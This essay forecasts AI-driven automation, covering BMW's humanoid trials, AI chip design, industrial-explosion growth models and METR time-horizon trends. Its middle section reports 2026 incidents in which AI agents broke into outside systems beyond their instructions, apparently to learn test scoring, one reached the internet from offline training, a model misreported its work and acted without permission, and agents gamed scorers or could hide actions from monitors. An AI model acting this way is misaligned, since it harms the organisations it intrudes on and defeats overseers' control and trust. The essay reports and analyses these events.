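Humanoid robots could in principle take over some of these remaining jobs without a new production line, because they fit into spaces designed for people. The most complete public record of their factory use comes from BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where robots from the start-up Figure AI worked in 2025.

Assembly Magazine (2025) reports that two robots in Figure's project at BMW picked up sheet-metal parts and placed them on a fixture, and a conventional robot arm then welded them. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports totals of more than 1,250 running hours and 90,000 parts loaded over 11 months, in ten-hour weekday shifts. BMW confirms in Torka's *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* that the robot supported the production of more than 30,000 cars, but gives the period as ten months.

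The robots therefore "contributed to 30,000 cars" by loading three pieces of metal for each car. Their running time would fill 125 ten-hour shifts, enough for one on roughly half the weekdays in 11 months, so much of the project must have been spent on preparation, testing and repair.

Figure's target was 84 seconds for a complete cycle, including up to 37 seconds for loading. At that pace, 30,000 cars would need 700 hours. The robots ran for 1,250 hours, or 150 seconds per car, so they got through much less work per hour than the target suggests. They may still have met the target for each cycle, because some of the difference may be time spent waiting for the rest of the line, and the robots may have been faster by the end.

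heise's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 helps build over 30,000 BMW X3s* lists two other targets, which were to place more than 99% of parts correctly in each shift and to need no human intervention. The published totals don't include how many placements failed or how often somebody had to help. Those are the figures another factory would need most. If a robot loads 720 parts in a shift, a 99% success rate still allows seven bad placements, and each could stop a welding line. heise also reports that the forearm broke down repeatedly because of heat, and that Figure redesigned its electronics.

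Engineers chose the task, arranged the racks and designed the fixture, so the project tested how well the robots could carry out a task that people had set up. A worker doing the same job could have moved to another station when the line changed, but nobody has shown that the robots could do that without new training.

### The 2026 trials and the companies' targets

Figure's newer robot has a harder job at the same plant. Parts arrive unsorted in large containers, and the robot has to put them on a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. Automated vehicles then take the trolley to the line. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026) calls this a first demonstration, and BMW's announcement gives no speed or error rate. In Leipzig, BMW Group is running tests and a pilot of AEON, a wheeled robot with a human-like upper body, for work on high-voltage batteries and components.

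Tesla has achieved much less with its Optimus humanoid robots than it planned. Musk told staff in March 2025 that the company hoped to build about 5,000 of them that year. In January 2026 he told investors that the robots weren't yet doing a material amount of work in Tesla's factories.

Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way* reports that he has also predicted that one Optimus could be five times as productive as a person because it can work around the clock. A year has 8,760 hours, and a full-time employee works perhaps 1,750 of them, so the robot would have to work at human speed every hour of the year, without stopping to charge or be repaired. The two robots at BMW ran for 1,250 hours in 11 months.

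Humanoids also have to compete with other machines. The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) says that they will need to match existing automation on cycle time, energy use and maintenance costs. *Toward deep automation* argues more strongly against humanoids, because a device that makes a single motion might cost a hundredth as much as a general-purpose robot and work ten times as fast. A chain of 1,000 such devices could therefore produce 1,000 times as much for the same money.

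Those ratios are hypothetical, and the chain is useless if the product changes. Somebody also has to design it, so factories build such chains only for products they make by the million, such as bottles and batteries. If AI made the design work cheap, specialised machinery would become worthwhile for much smaller runs. Progress in planning could then remove workers from more factories than progress in humanoids.

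### AI in production planning

There is much less evidence of AI planning factory work than of AI planning software development. Companies have used optimisation programs to schedule production for decades, but people give those programs the list of jobs, the machines and the rules. Similarly, software for machine tools has long calculated the exact path of a cutter once a machinist has chosen the tools and the order of the cuts. Newer AI products, such as one from the British company CloudNC, draft those choices too, at least for simpler parts, and a machinist then checks them.

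BMW uses AI in smaller ways. Torka describes 3D simulations that engineers use to improve a process before any parts arrive, and an inspection system that uses images and sound to check for defects and alerts workers on the line. These tools are at about AL2 on the automation scale.

### Chip design

AI has gone further in designing computer chips. Engineers first describe the circuit in register-transfer level (RTL) code. Software converts the code into logic gates, and other tools arrange and connect the gates on the chip. After final checks, called sign-off, the company sends the design to a factory, a step called tape-out. A mistake at this step can cause months of delay and cost a lot of money.

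On 18 November 2026, OpenAI claimed that AMD had included circuit changes proposed by OpenAI's models in a design it sent for manufacture. The changes improved parts of an unreleased AMD graphics chip by up to 14% on a combined measure of power use, speed and area. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* reports OpenAI's estimate that the models did a year's worth of design work in under five months.

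Hardwareluxx's *KI optimiert KI-Chips* points out that the 14% is a maximum for individual blocks. The whole chip will improve by less. OpenAI didn't name the AMD products, so outsiders can't check the claim yet. Even when the chip goes on sale, buyers won't be able to tell which circuits came from a model.

OpenAI developed Jalapeño, its own chip for running AI models, with Broadcom. OpenAI used its models to shrink the logic in one type of computing unit by 13% and in another by 10%, and measurements on finished chips confirmed the savings. If the first type filled a fifth of the chip, its saving would free 2.6% of the total area.

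OpenAI (2026) announced in June that its Jalapeño chip had gone from design to production in nine months. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware team, told Tom's Hardware (*‘This is how AI should be used’*) that 18 months to two years used to be normal. That comparison is loose, because his team also saved time by avoiding some difficult technologies. A revised version then improved performance per watt by up to 25%, so the first left a lot of room for improvement.

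Ho repeatedly stressed that skilled engineers guided the models. The team used the industry's standard sign-off tools, and he said there was no real alternative to them. So people chose the architecture and authorised the tape-out, while models wrote and improved pieces of the design. Most of this sounds like AL3.

OpenAI has tested its models on more independent work using two small open-source processor designs. Each model had to make a processor faster within a fixed text budget, without knowing which programs the processor would run. Designs that didn't work or took up more than 16 times the original area scored zero. GPT-6.2 Astra did best. In a second test, the models produced better results when they designed a processor from its written specification than when they improved existing code. Designing from a specification is closer to machine-planned work, although the processors were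 tiny and engineers had already written the specifications.

A commercial product may follow. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* describes an agreement between OpenAI and Synopsys, one of the three main makers of chip-design tools. Engineers would give an agent an objective, such as lower power use, and the agent would run the tools until the work was ready for review. That would be AL4, but the companies haven't announced a release date.

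Chip design probably leads other kinds of industrial planning because a computer can check the work, which is also why the Bun port went so well. Before anyone makes a rewritten circuit, a computer can check whether it still does the same thing, how large it is and how fast it runs. Computers have more trouble checking whether a plastic clip will survive a thousand openings or whether a robot can thread a cable behind a bracket, so the planner has to try it, and each attempt takes materials and time.

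Faster design also does not speed up manufacturing. OpenAI unveiled Jalapeño in June 2026 but expected only small deployments late in the year and a broader rollout in 2027.

### The industrial explosion

Some researchers expect that limit to loosen greatly once robots can build robots. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, called the result an "industrial explosion" in 2025. In their account, AI first directs human workers, as Luna does at Andon Market, and then robot factories take over the work and multiply.

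*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) assumes that AGI already exists, defined as AI that can do all human cognitive work at a competitive cost. Binder argues that AGI could also learn to operate robots, because remote work already requires spatial reasoning and real-time control. He estimates that a $30,000 humanoid robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour employee would pay for itself in six weeks.

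That figure is right only if the factory would otherwise pay somebody for all 168 hours of the week. In a plant with a single 40-hour shift, payback would take 25 weeks, which would still make it a very good investment.

Today a company that builds a second factory needs a second workforce, and there are only so many workers. If machines can be the workforce, an economy can put nearly all of its output into making more machines. To estimate how fast it could grow, Binder uses US government tables from 2017 that record what 402 industries buy from each other, along with data on the equipment each one owns. In simplified form, he looks for the mix of industries $x$ that allows the highest growth rate $g$ in

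$$x = Ax + gBx$$

where $A$ is what each industry uses up per unit of output, including worn-out equipment, and $B$ is the equipment and buildings it needs per unit of yearly output. Whatever the economy doesn't use up goes into growth.

As a simple example, suppose there is only one industry. Making $1 of output uses up $0.50 of materials and equipment, and producing $1 of output a year requires $0.70 worth of equipment. If the remaining $0.50 buys new equipment, output grows at a rate of 0.5/0.7, or about 71% a year compounded continuously, and doubles in just under a year ($\ln 2/0.71$). The dollar figures are invented, but Binder's tables also give a doubling time of roughly a year.

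The doubling time depends heavily on how much equipment a unit of output needs. If each unit needed $1.40 worth of equipment instead of $0.70, the doubling time would be nearly two years. The cost of the robots matters much less, because they are a small part of all the equipment. Binder finds that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computer chips would barely change the growth rate.

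An economy that has already reorganised itself around making machines would double every year. Binder expects today's economy to take several years to double its overall production. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

### Objections to yearly doubling

Mines, power stations and chip factories take years to build, which is a common objection to the forecast and weakens it without overturning it. Delays slow growth because the economy has to start building today for the larger economy that will exist when the work is finished. In the one-industry example, if all equipment took a year to build, the doubling time would rise from about 12 months to 18. If it took three years, output would still double in a little under two and a half years. Binder's own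 calculation with construction delays gives a doubling time of well under two years.

Supply chains could be a larger problem than the tables suggest. The tables have 402 categories, which is detailed by the standards of economics, but each category covers thousands of products. A category can double its output only if the makers of its most specialised parts can double theirs, and some machines have only one or two suppliers in the world. An AI system could learn to make those parts, but that takes longer than ordering more of them.

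Critics also expect energy, land and machinery to become expensive once demand for robots surges. Binder agrees that the prices of physical goods would rise at first but, on his assumptions, a humanoid would pay for itself in 60 weeks even at ten times the price. High interest rates would discourage investment in power stations more than in robots, because power stations take far longer to pay for themselves. This is another reason to think electricity supply would limit early growth.

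Binder's reply is fairly strong on raw materials. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even a large increase in its cost would have little effect. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. If countries also chose not to burn coal and gas, the doubling time would move closer to two years.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that humanoids make economic sense only if they can manipulate objects about as well as people do, and he doesn't think they will get there soon. Human hands have some 17,000 touch sensors, and current training methods do little to reproduce the sense of touch. *The AI industrial explosion part 5* replies that most work doesn't need such good hands. People who use simple two-fingered hooks as artificial hands can farm and weld, and tools can be bolted onto machines.

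The same essay estimates how much dexterity an economy devoted to heavy industry would require. More than half of the tasks are unnecessary or could be done remotely, mostly because they are paperwork and coordination. Another 6% involve driving or operating a machine, and 8% involve looking at something and judging it. The remaining 33% require movement and dexterity. About half of that manual work is in factories, a third is outdoors, and 18% is in maintenance and repair.

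Repair is the hardest to automate, since breakdowns are irregular and often happen in cramped places. It makes up about 6% of all the tasks, or one in 17. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because workers replaced by machines could move to the remaining tasks. By the same reasoning, leaving all repairs to people would allow 17-fold growth, or about four doublings.

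But that assumes office workers and drivers can quickly become competent industrial electricians. Training takes years, and with yearly doublings, demand for repairers would also double each year. Unless AI could guide beginners through the work, repair would probably slow growth long before the 17-fold limit.

Binder's growth rates apply only after AGI arrives, and he writes that nobody knows whether that will be in 2030 or 2050. The humanoid trials at BMW don't mark the start of the process he describes, because people still plan the work and build and repair the robots.

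### From thousands of humanoids to millions

A doubling time converts into a date once there is a starting number and a target. The robot federation's figures imply about 330 million manufacturing employees worldwide (5 million robots divided by 152 per 10,000). One humanoid for every ten of them would be 33 million. Nobody has a good count of the humanoids that do regular factory work, so suppose that there are 20,000 at the end of 2026. The number of doublings needed is

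$$\log_2\frac{33{,}000{,}000}{20{,}000}\approx 10.7$$

| Doubling time | Years needed | One humanoid per ten workers |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5.3 | 2032 |
| 1 year | 10.7 | 2037 |
| 2 years | 21.4 | 2048 |
| 8 years, as for industrial robots in 2025 | 86 | 2112 |

The starting number matters much less than the doubling time. If the true starting number were 80,000 humanoids, growth would need two fewer doublings, which would bring the date forward by two years at yearly doubling. If each robot could cover three shifts at human speed, a third as many could do the same work, saving another 1.6 doublings.

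The growth rate is also unlikely to stay constant. The early doublings are easy, because the car industry already makes far more motors and batteries than 20,000 humanoids need. But with yearly doubling, the final year alone would require more than 16 million new humanoids, about 27 times the number of industrial robots that factories worldwide installed in 2025.

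## The pauses of 2026: agents that exceeded their instructions

Growth curves like these assume that companies will build and use new machines as fast as they can. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic deliberately slowed down after their agents broke into computer systems that nobody had asked them to enter. Between July and October, OpenAI twice stopped some of its most important training and cancelled a model it had planned to release. The delays came to only weeks, and OpenAI had other AI systems do most of the extra supervision.

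### The Hugging Face break-in

During an internal test of their hacking skills between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test would be scored, pursuing their assigned goal by means nobody had authorised.

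OpenAI didn't discover until 20 July that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and hadn't covered every run in which models used tools. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, writes that the problem began two months earlier, when models learned to exploit flaws in their training.

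Help Net Security reports that on the day of the discovery, OpenAI shut down a service used for training and stopped its leading models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters. OpenAI soon restored a limited way to run code, then checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume.

### The August pause

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. Other research and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

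OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run for longer, until 28 August, while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. If the hold began with the discovery in July, it lasted a little under six weeks. Many jobs involving GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI hadn't yet released, were still waiting for more secure systems in mid-August. "We are very far from everything running back to normal," said Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's safety and alignment work, as quoted by Forkast. OpenAI began releasing Astra sixteen days after the announcement.

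Some of the delay would probably have happened even without the break-in. On 7 August OpenAI had concluded that Astra might have reached "Critical", the level of hacking ability that requires the strictest precautions under its safety policy.

Anthropic had similar trouble. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April, and in September it disclosed a fourth incident. It stopped its external hacking tests and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. These measures may have delayed Anthropic by a few weeks, but they didn't end the acceleration that METR found there in the autumn.

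### Eleven days in September

On 20 September an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be training offline reached the internet. It sent at least 20 questions to an outside chatbot, including one about the capital of France, according to Exame's *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026). The questions were harmless, but OpenAI had judged the training safe to run on the assumption that the agent couldn't get online.

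Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the automated monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, staff who receive the most serious kind of alert should pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. If this alert was of that kind, staff took more than four times as long as the rules allow. An obvious remedy is to let the monitor stop the run itself, which would take another decision away from people.

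OpenAI stopped the affected run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The wider pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites over the summer, according to the Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). The agents obtained only public information, though in one case they posted it elsewhere.

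OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, according to its statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That count starts on the day of the incident, but OpenAI announced the wider pause on 25 September, so most of the work may have stopped for only about six days.

OpenAI had required itself to confirm that it had closed the gap and to test its defences further before resuming. It had teams of AI agents try to escape, and they found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. The new training runs have no internet access, and the model involved in the incident will not resume training.

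Sydney von Arx, founder of the AI safety organisation Nightingale, asked whether OpenAI would find the root cause or just patch the problem and restart as quickly as possible. The repairs made escape harder, but they don't explain why the agent tried it. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that the training already correctly penalised the behaviour, so the cause wasn't simply that OpenAI had rewarded the wrong thing.

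Outsiders also haven't confirmed all the repairs. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. These came from a review earlier in the year, so they don't show that the September repairs failed. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

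### A model that didn't ask

On 28 September OpenAI said it had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was meant to handle longer jobs with less help. In tests it sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, or misreported what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor.

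OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between persistence and staying within authorised limits. An agent can't be left alone with a long job if it either gives up at the first obstacle or gets round every one. Time horizons and success rates measure only whether the agent finishes, so they probably make unsupervised work look closer than it is.

Developers also don't yet have a dependable test of whether an agent will stay within its limits. After the July break-in, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a very hard or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The order was reversed in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. Astra attacked targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, and Sol did in 6.3%. An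 agent that passes one test could easily misbehave in a situation that its developer didn't think to test.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November US time. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 in October, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than planned for a better Astra, depending on the intended October date. Mynavi News reports in *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) that, before the new release, Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on some coding benchmarks and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken it on a general index.

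GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first public model that OpenAI rates "High" for its ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). In response, OpenAI widened its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests, but it didn't hold the model back.

### How much time OpenAI lost

The two pauses stopped reinforcement learning on OpenAI's leading models for at most 25 of the 73 days from 20 July to 1 October. If all progress depended on the largest run, the hold on that run and the September pause together delayed progress by about seven weeks. The true delay was probably shorter, because researchers could work on other things. Their use of agents also kept growing.

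OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again. If training were paused a third of the time, 18 months of training would take 27 months, and OpenAI's automated AI researcher would arrive around the end of 2028 instead of in March. This estimate is pessimistic because it assumes that only training limits progress and that OpenAI never gets better at containing its agents.

The monitoring could cause a longer delay than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the models being monitored. With a fixed amount of computing power, those models would do a sixth less work. If computing power doubled every year, making up the loss would take about three months ($12\log_2 1.2 \approx 3.2$). This delay to growth would happen only once, and it would be shorter if much of OpenAI's computing needs no monitoring.

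### People on call

At OpenAI, small detectors now check a model's internal activity at every token (a short piece of text) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. A likely breach of a critical security limit triggers an urgent alert to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools and models at least as capable as Sol, and whenever Astra uses tools.

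People now have a clearer duty to step in, but they still see only what the monitors pass on, which was already a tiny share of the agents' activity. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. People decided when training could resume and whether to release GPT-6.1, but they already had that authority before July. The agents lost some permissions, most clearly internet access during training.

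This arrangement depends heavily on monitors and barriers because developers can't reliably tell whether they can trust an agent. Pistillo and colleagues point out that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had trained to misbehave. They worry that a misbehaving agent could influence the training of its successors, which would then be more capable and harder to catch.

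### The proposal to pace the frontier

On 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the companies to coordinate how fast they advance, and for global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first of these steps. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it, and Elon Musk endorsed the proposal.

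The promises made so far don't amount to a slowdown, because outside evaluators needn't delay anything. Coordination on pace could cause a delay, and its length would depend on how much the companies slowed and for how long. If progress ran at half speed for a year, every later milestone would come six months late, and forecasts that assume no deliberate slowing would need to shift six months later.

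The best argument for coordination is that a company that slows down alone can lose its lead, as OpenAI did for a few weeks in the autumn. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model on its own over safety concerns. Meta's delay doesn't show that every company would do the same.

President Trump objected that the US leads China in AI and that its rivals want to stop its progress. He said the country would not be "putting on brakes". A pause of 11 days can't reduce a country's lead by much, so his objection applies mainly to a long slowdown that China doesn't join. OpenAI has still asked for binding rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) calls for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, and for state laws until Congress acts. Federal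 rules would stop American companies from gaining an advantage over each other by skipping precautions, but Trump's position makes strict federal rules seem unlikely soon.

### Decisions that the law reserves for people

Some laws limit what AI may decide no matter how capable it becomes, but they apply only to certain kinds of work. California's 2026 ban covers firing decisions that AI makes alone. It would probably have changed little at Andon Market, where staff reviewed Luna's recommendation to dismiss an employee before carrying it out. A company can satisfy such a rule by having a manager approve whatever the agent suggests.

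The EU AI Act goes further by requiring human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include AI used to hire, promote or dismiss people, assess their creditworthiness or decide university admissions, and some AI used in policing, migration, courts and critical infrastructure. A competent person must be able to understand the system, overrule it and stop it. That person usually doesn't have to approve each decision, so an agent could still lead the work under supervision.

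The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for most such uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. OpenAI hopes to have its automated researcher between those dates, but the duties mostly don't apply to AI research or ordinary software development, where agents already do the most work.

The rules would apply to part of Mona's job at the café in Stockholm. From December 2027, someone would have to be able to overrule Mona's choice of baristas, but the rules would not stop Mona from continuing to order eggs, which the café has no stove to cook.

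## AI 2027 and forecasts from trend lines

The best-known forecast of an early handover to machines is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In this scenario, AI systems take over AI research during 2027. The group has since revised its dates several times, and for most of that period its main evidence was METR's time horizons.

### METR's series

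The length of task that leading models complete with a 50% success rate has grown from half a minute to roughly two working days in about three and a half years.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
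| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 17.4 hours |

The last value is the one Malo and colleagues use, and the others come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The most recent values are very rough. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. In January, 31 of METR's 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest (METR, 2026). When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

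Malo and colleagues wrote in October that METR no longer actively updated the series. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stopped at May, but it said METR intended to add new measurements. On 20 November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. The models were weaker at work that required judgement. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

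The growth rate depends on which models the trend line covers:

| Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| 2023 to April 2026 | 129 days | 7.1-fold |
| 2024 to January 2026 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The first rate comes from METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the second from Malo and colleagues, and the third from METR's January update.

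Doublings of the horizon also don't always represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length. In this reanalysis, tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

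The horizon grew faster once models got past the easy stretch, although one might have expected growth to slow. It took 21 months to grow tenfold from GPT-4 to o1, then 14 months to grow 18-fold from o1 to Opus 4.6. Growth was faster in the second period even if Opus 4.6's true horizon was only 5 hours.

### When the horizon reaches a month

A work-month is about 167 hours. Starting from 17.4 hours and doubling every 129 days, the horizon gets there in

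$$129\times\log_2\frac{167}{17.4}\approx 421\text{ days}$$

which is 3.3 doublings, or about 14 months. Counting from April 2026, that gives June 2027.

Malo and colleagues give September 2027, with a range from April 2027 to February 2028. They start from a line fitted through many models instead of the highest point, and their dates imply that the line was at only about 10 hours in April 2026. They also excluded Mythos Preview, which would have raised the line, because its horizon exceeds 16 hours. Starting at 10 hours instead of 17.4 delays the forecast date by a little over three months.

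Requiring 80% success instead of 50% makes a larger difference. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is 3.1 hours, two and a half doublings shorter than its 50% horizon. The line fitted to models since 2023 reaches an 80% horizon of one work-month in September 2028, and the slower line, fitted to models since 2019, reaches it in August 2030.

Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph of 50% success doesn't address reliability at all. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and that a few broken ones would ruin the result. It expects a similar trend at higher success rates. If its fitted curve held up to 99%, Mythos Preview's 99% horizon would be about three and a half minutes, and even on the faster trend, the 99% horizon wouldn't reach a work-month until about August 2030.

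So far, progress has been faster than extrapolations of this series predicted. In March 2025, METR's trend implied that AI would reach a horizon of one work-month between late 2028 and early 2031 (Infobae, *Inteligencia artificial*, 2025). Malo and colleagues fitted a line to models from 2023 and 2024 alone and found that all eight later frontier models had beaten it, typically by a factor of 3.6. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, after Opus 4.6, she thought that guess was much too conservative (Cotra, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). This record is a good reason not to assume that the trend is about to flatten, but it covers only a few years and mostly one kind of work.

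### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program scores them. None involves working with other agents, and few penalize mistakes. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that we can learn almost nothing from the graph about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because the tasks have features like these and because METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people.

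METR accepts much of this. It writes that agents do worse on messier tasks and that their results drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work. The people it timed were also new to each project, so a task that took them eight hours might take an employee who knew the code much less time.

But Witkin's conclusion is too strong, because METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the lengths of the time horizons differed greatly between fields. Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people also seem to affect the length of the horizons more than their growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis under various assumptions about those estimates, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, which would shift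 the date when they reach a work-month by about five months.

Cheating can distort the scores as well. An agent may satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, much as Bun's agents did with their empty stubs. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, which several people then review to correct the scores. Any cheating they miss matters most among the longest tasks, because there are only 31. Wrongly crediting a model with three of them would raise its success rate on those tasks by about ten percentage points.

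The gap between benchmark tasks and real work may be large. In October the trend line through METR's data gave a time horizon of nearly 30 hours, while OpenAI's success rates on real requests implied a horizon of about two hours. If the two-hour horizon doubled every five months, it would reach a work-month in mid-2029, though this date is as rough as the two-hour estimate.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares such data from OpenAI and Google with the forecasts and argues that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied. If he is right, shifting the benchmark dates by a fixed amount won't correct them.

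### How the AI Futures model sets a date

Until November the group's main forecasts were for the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's model tracks effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. The model also needs an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes three ways to make this estimate.

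The original method extends METR's time-horizon trend until it reaches the horizon that the forecaster judges an Automated Coder would need. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo cut his required 80% horizon from three years to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With the four-month doubling time he was using, that change alone moves the forecast date about six months earlier.

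His median for the Automated Coder was then mid-2028. Malo and colleagues' trend lines reach an 80% horizon of one work-year between January 2030 and August 2032, so his forecast depended on growth speeding up. By August the group had concluded that the method had huge weaknesses, because it was unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough and forecasters disagreed strongly about how much growth would speed up.

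The group now prefers coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the simple version of this method assumes that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. If uplift is $u$ today, the excess doubles every $d$ months and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of $U$, the wait in months is

$$d\,\log_2\frac{U-1}{u-1}$$

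In August, Kokotajlo's median estimates were $u$ = 2, $d$ = 5 months and $U$ = 20. The excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

The starting value is hard to measure, and the date depends heavily on it. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April, and putting 4 into the same formula gives September 2027. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, 1.04, comes from a METR study and gives the spring of 2030. (METR thought the study's results were biased downwards, because developers who found AI useful were less willing to take part.)

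The third way uses revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters guess how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn, then work out when the index would reach the score that matches that revenue. Revenue is easier to measure than uplift, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to serving customers.

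Each forecaster weights the three methods, and the model then simulates progress from the present. As AI does more of the coding and gets better at choosing experiments, algorithms improve faster. Effective compute then grows faster, and the next AI models can automate more of the research. Since August, the simulation also assumes that a company must train a new AI model before it can benefit from better algorithms, which makes the most explosive outcomes less likely.

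Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. But he had chosen the parameters for each, and the group acknowledges that its members may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

### How the dates have moved

Even when *AI 2027* came out, one of its writers, Eli Lifland, had a median forecast of 2030, not 2027, for a superhuman coder. That milestone is slightly more demanding than the Automated Coder.

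In December 2025 the group released a new model with later dates. 一色, in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, gives its headline results as May 2031 for the Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. The forecasters' own medians differed from these, and they soon moved back:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Around the turn of 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
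| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |

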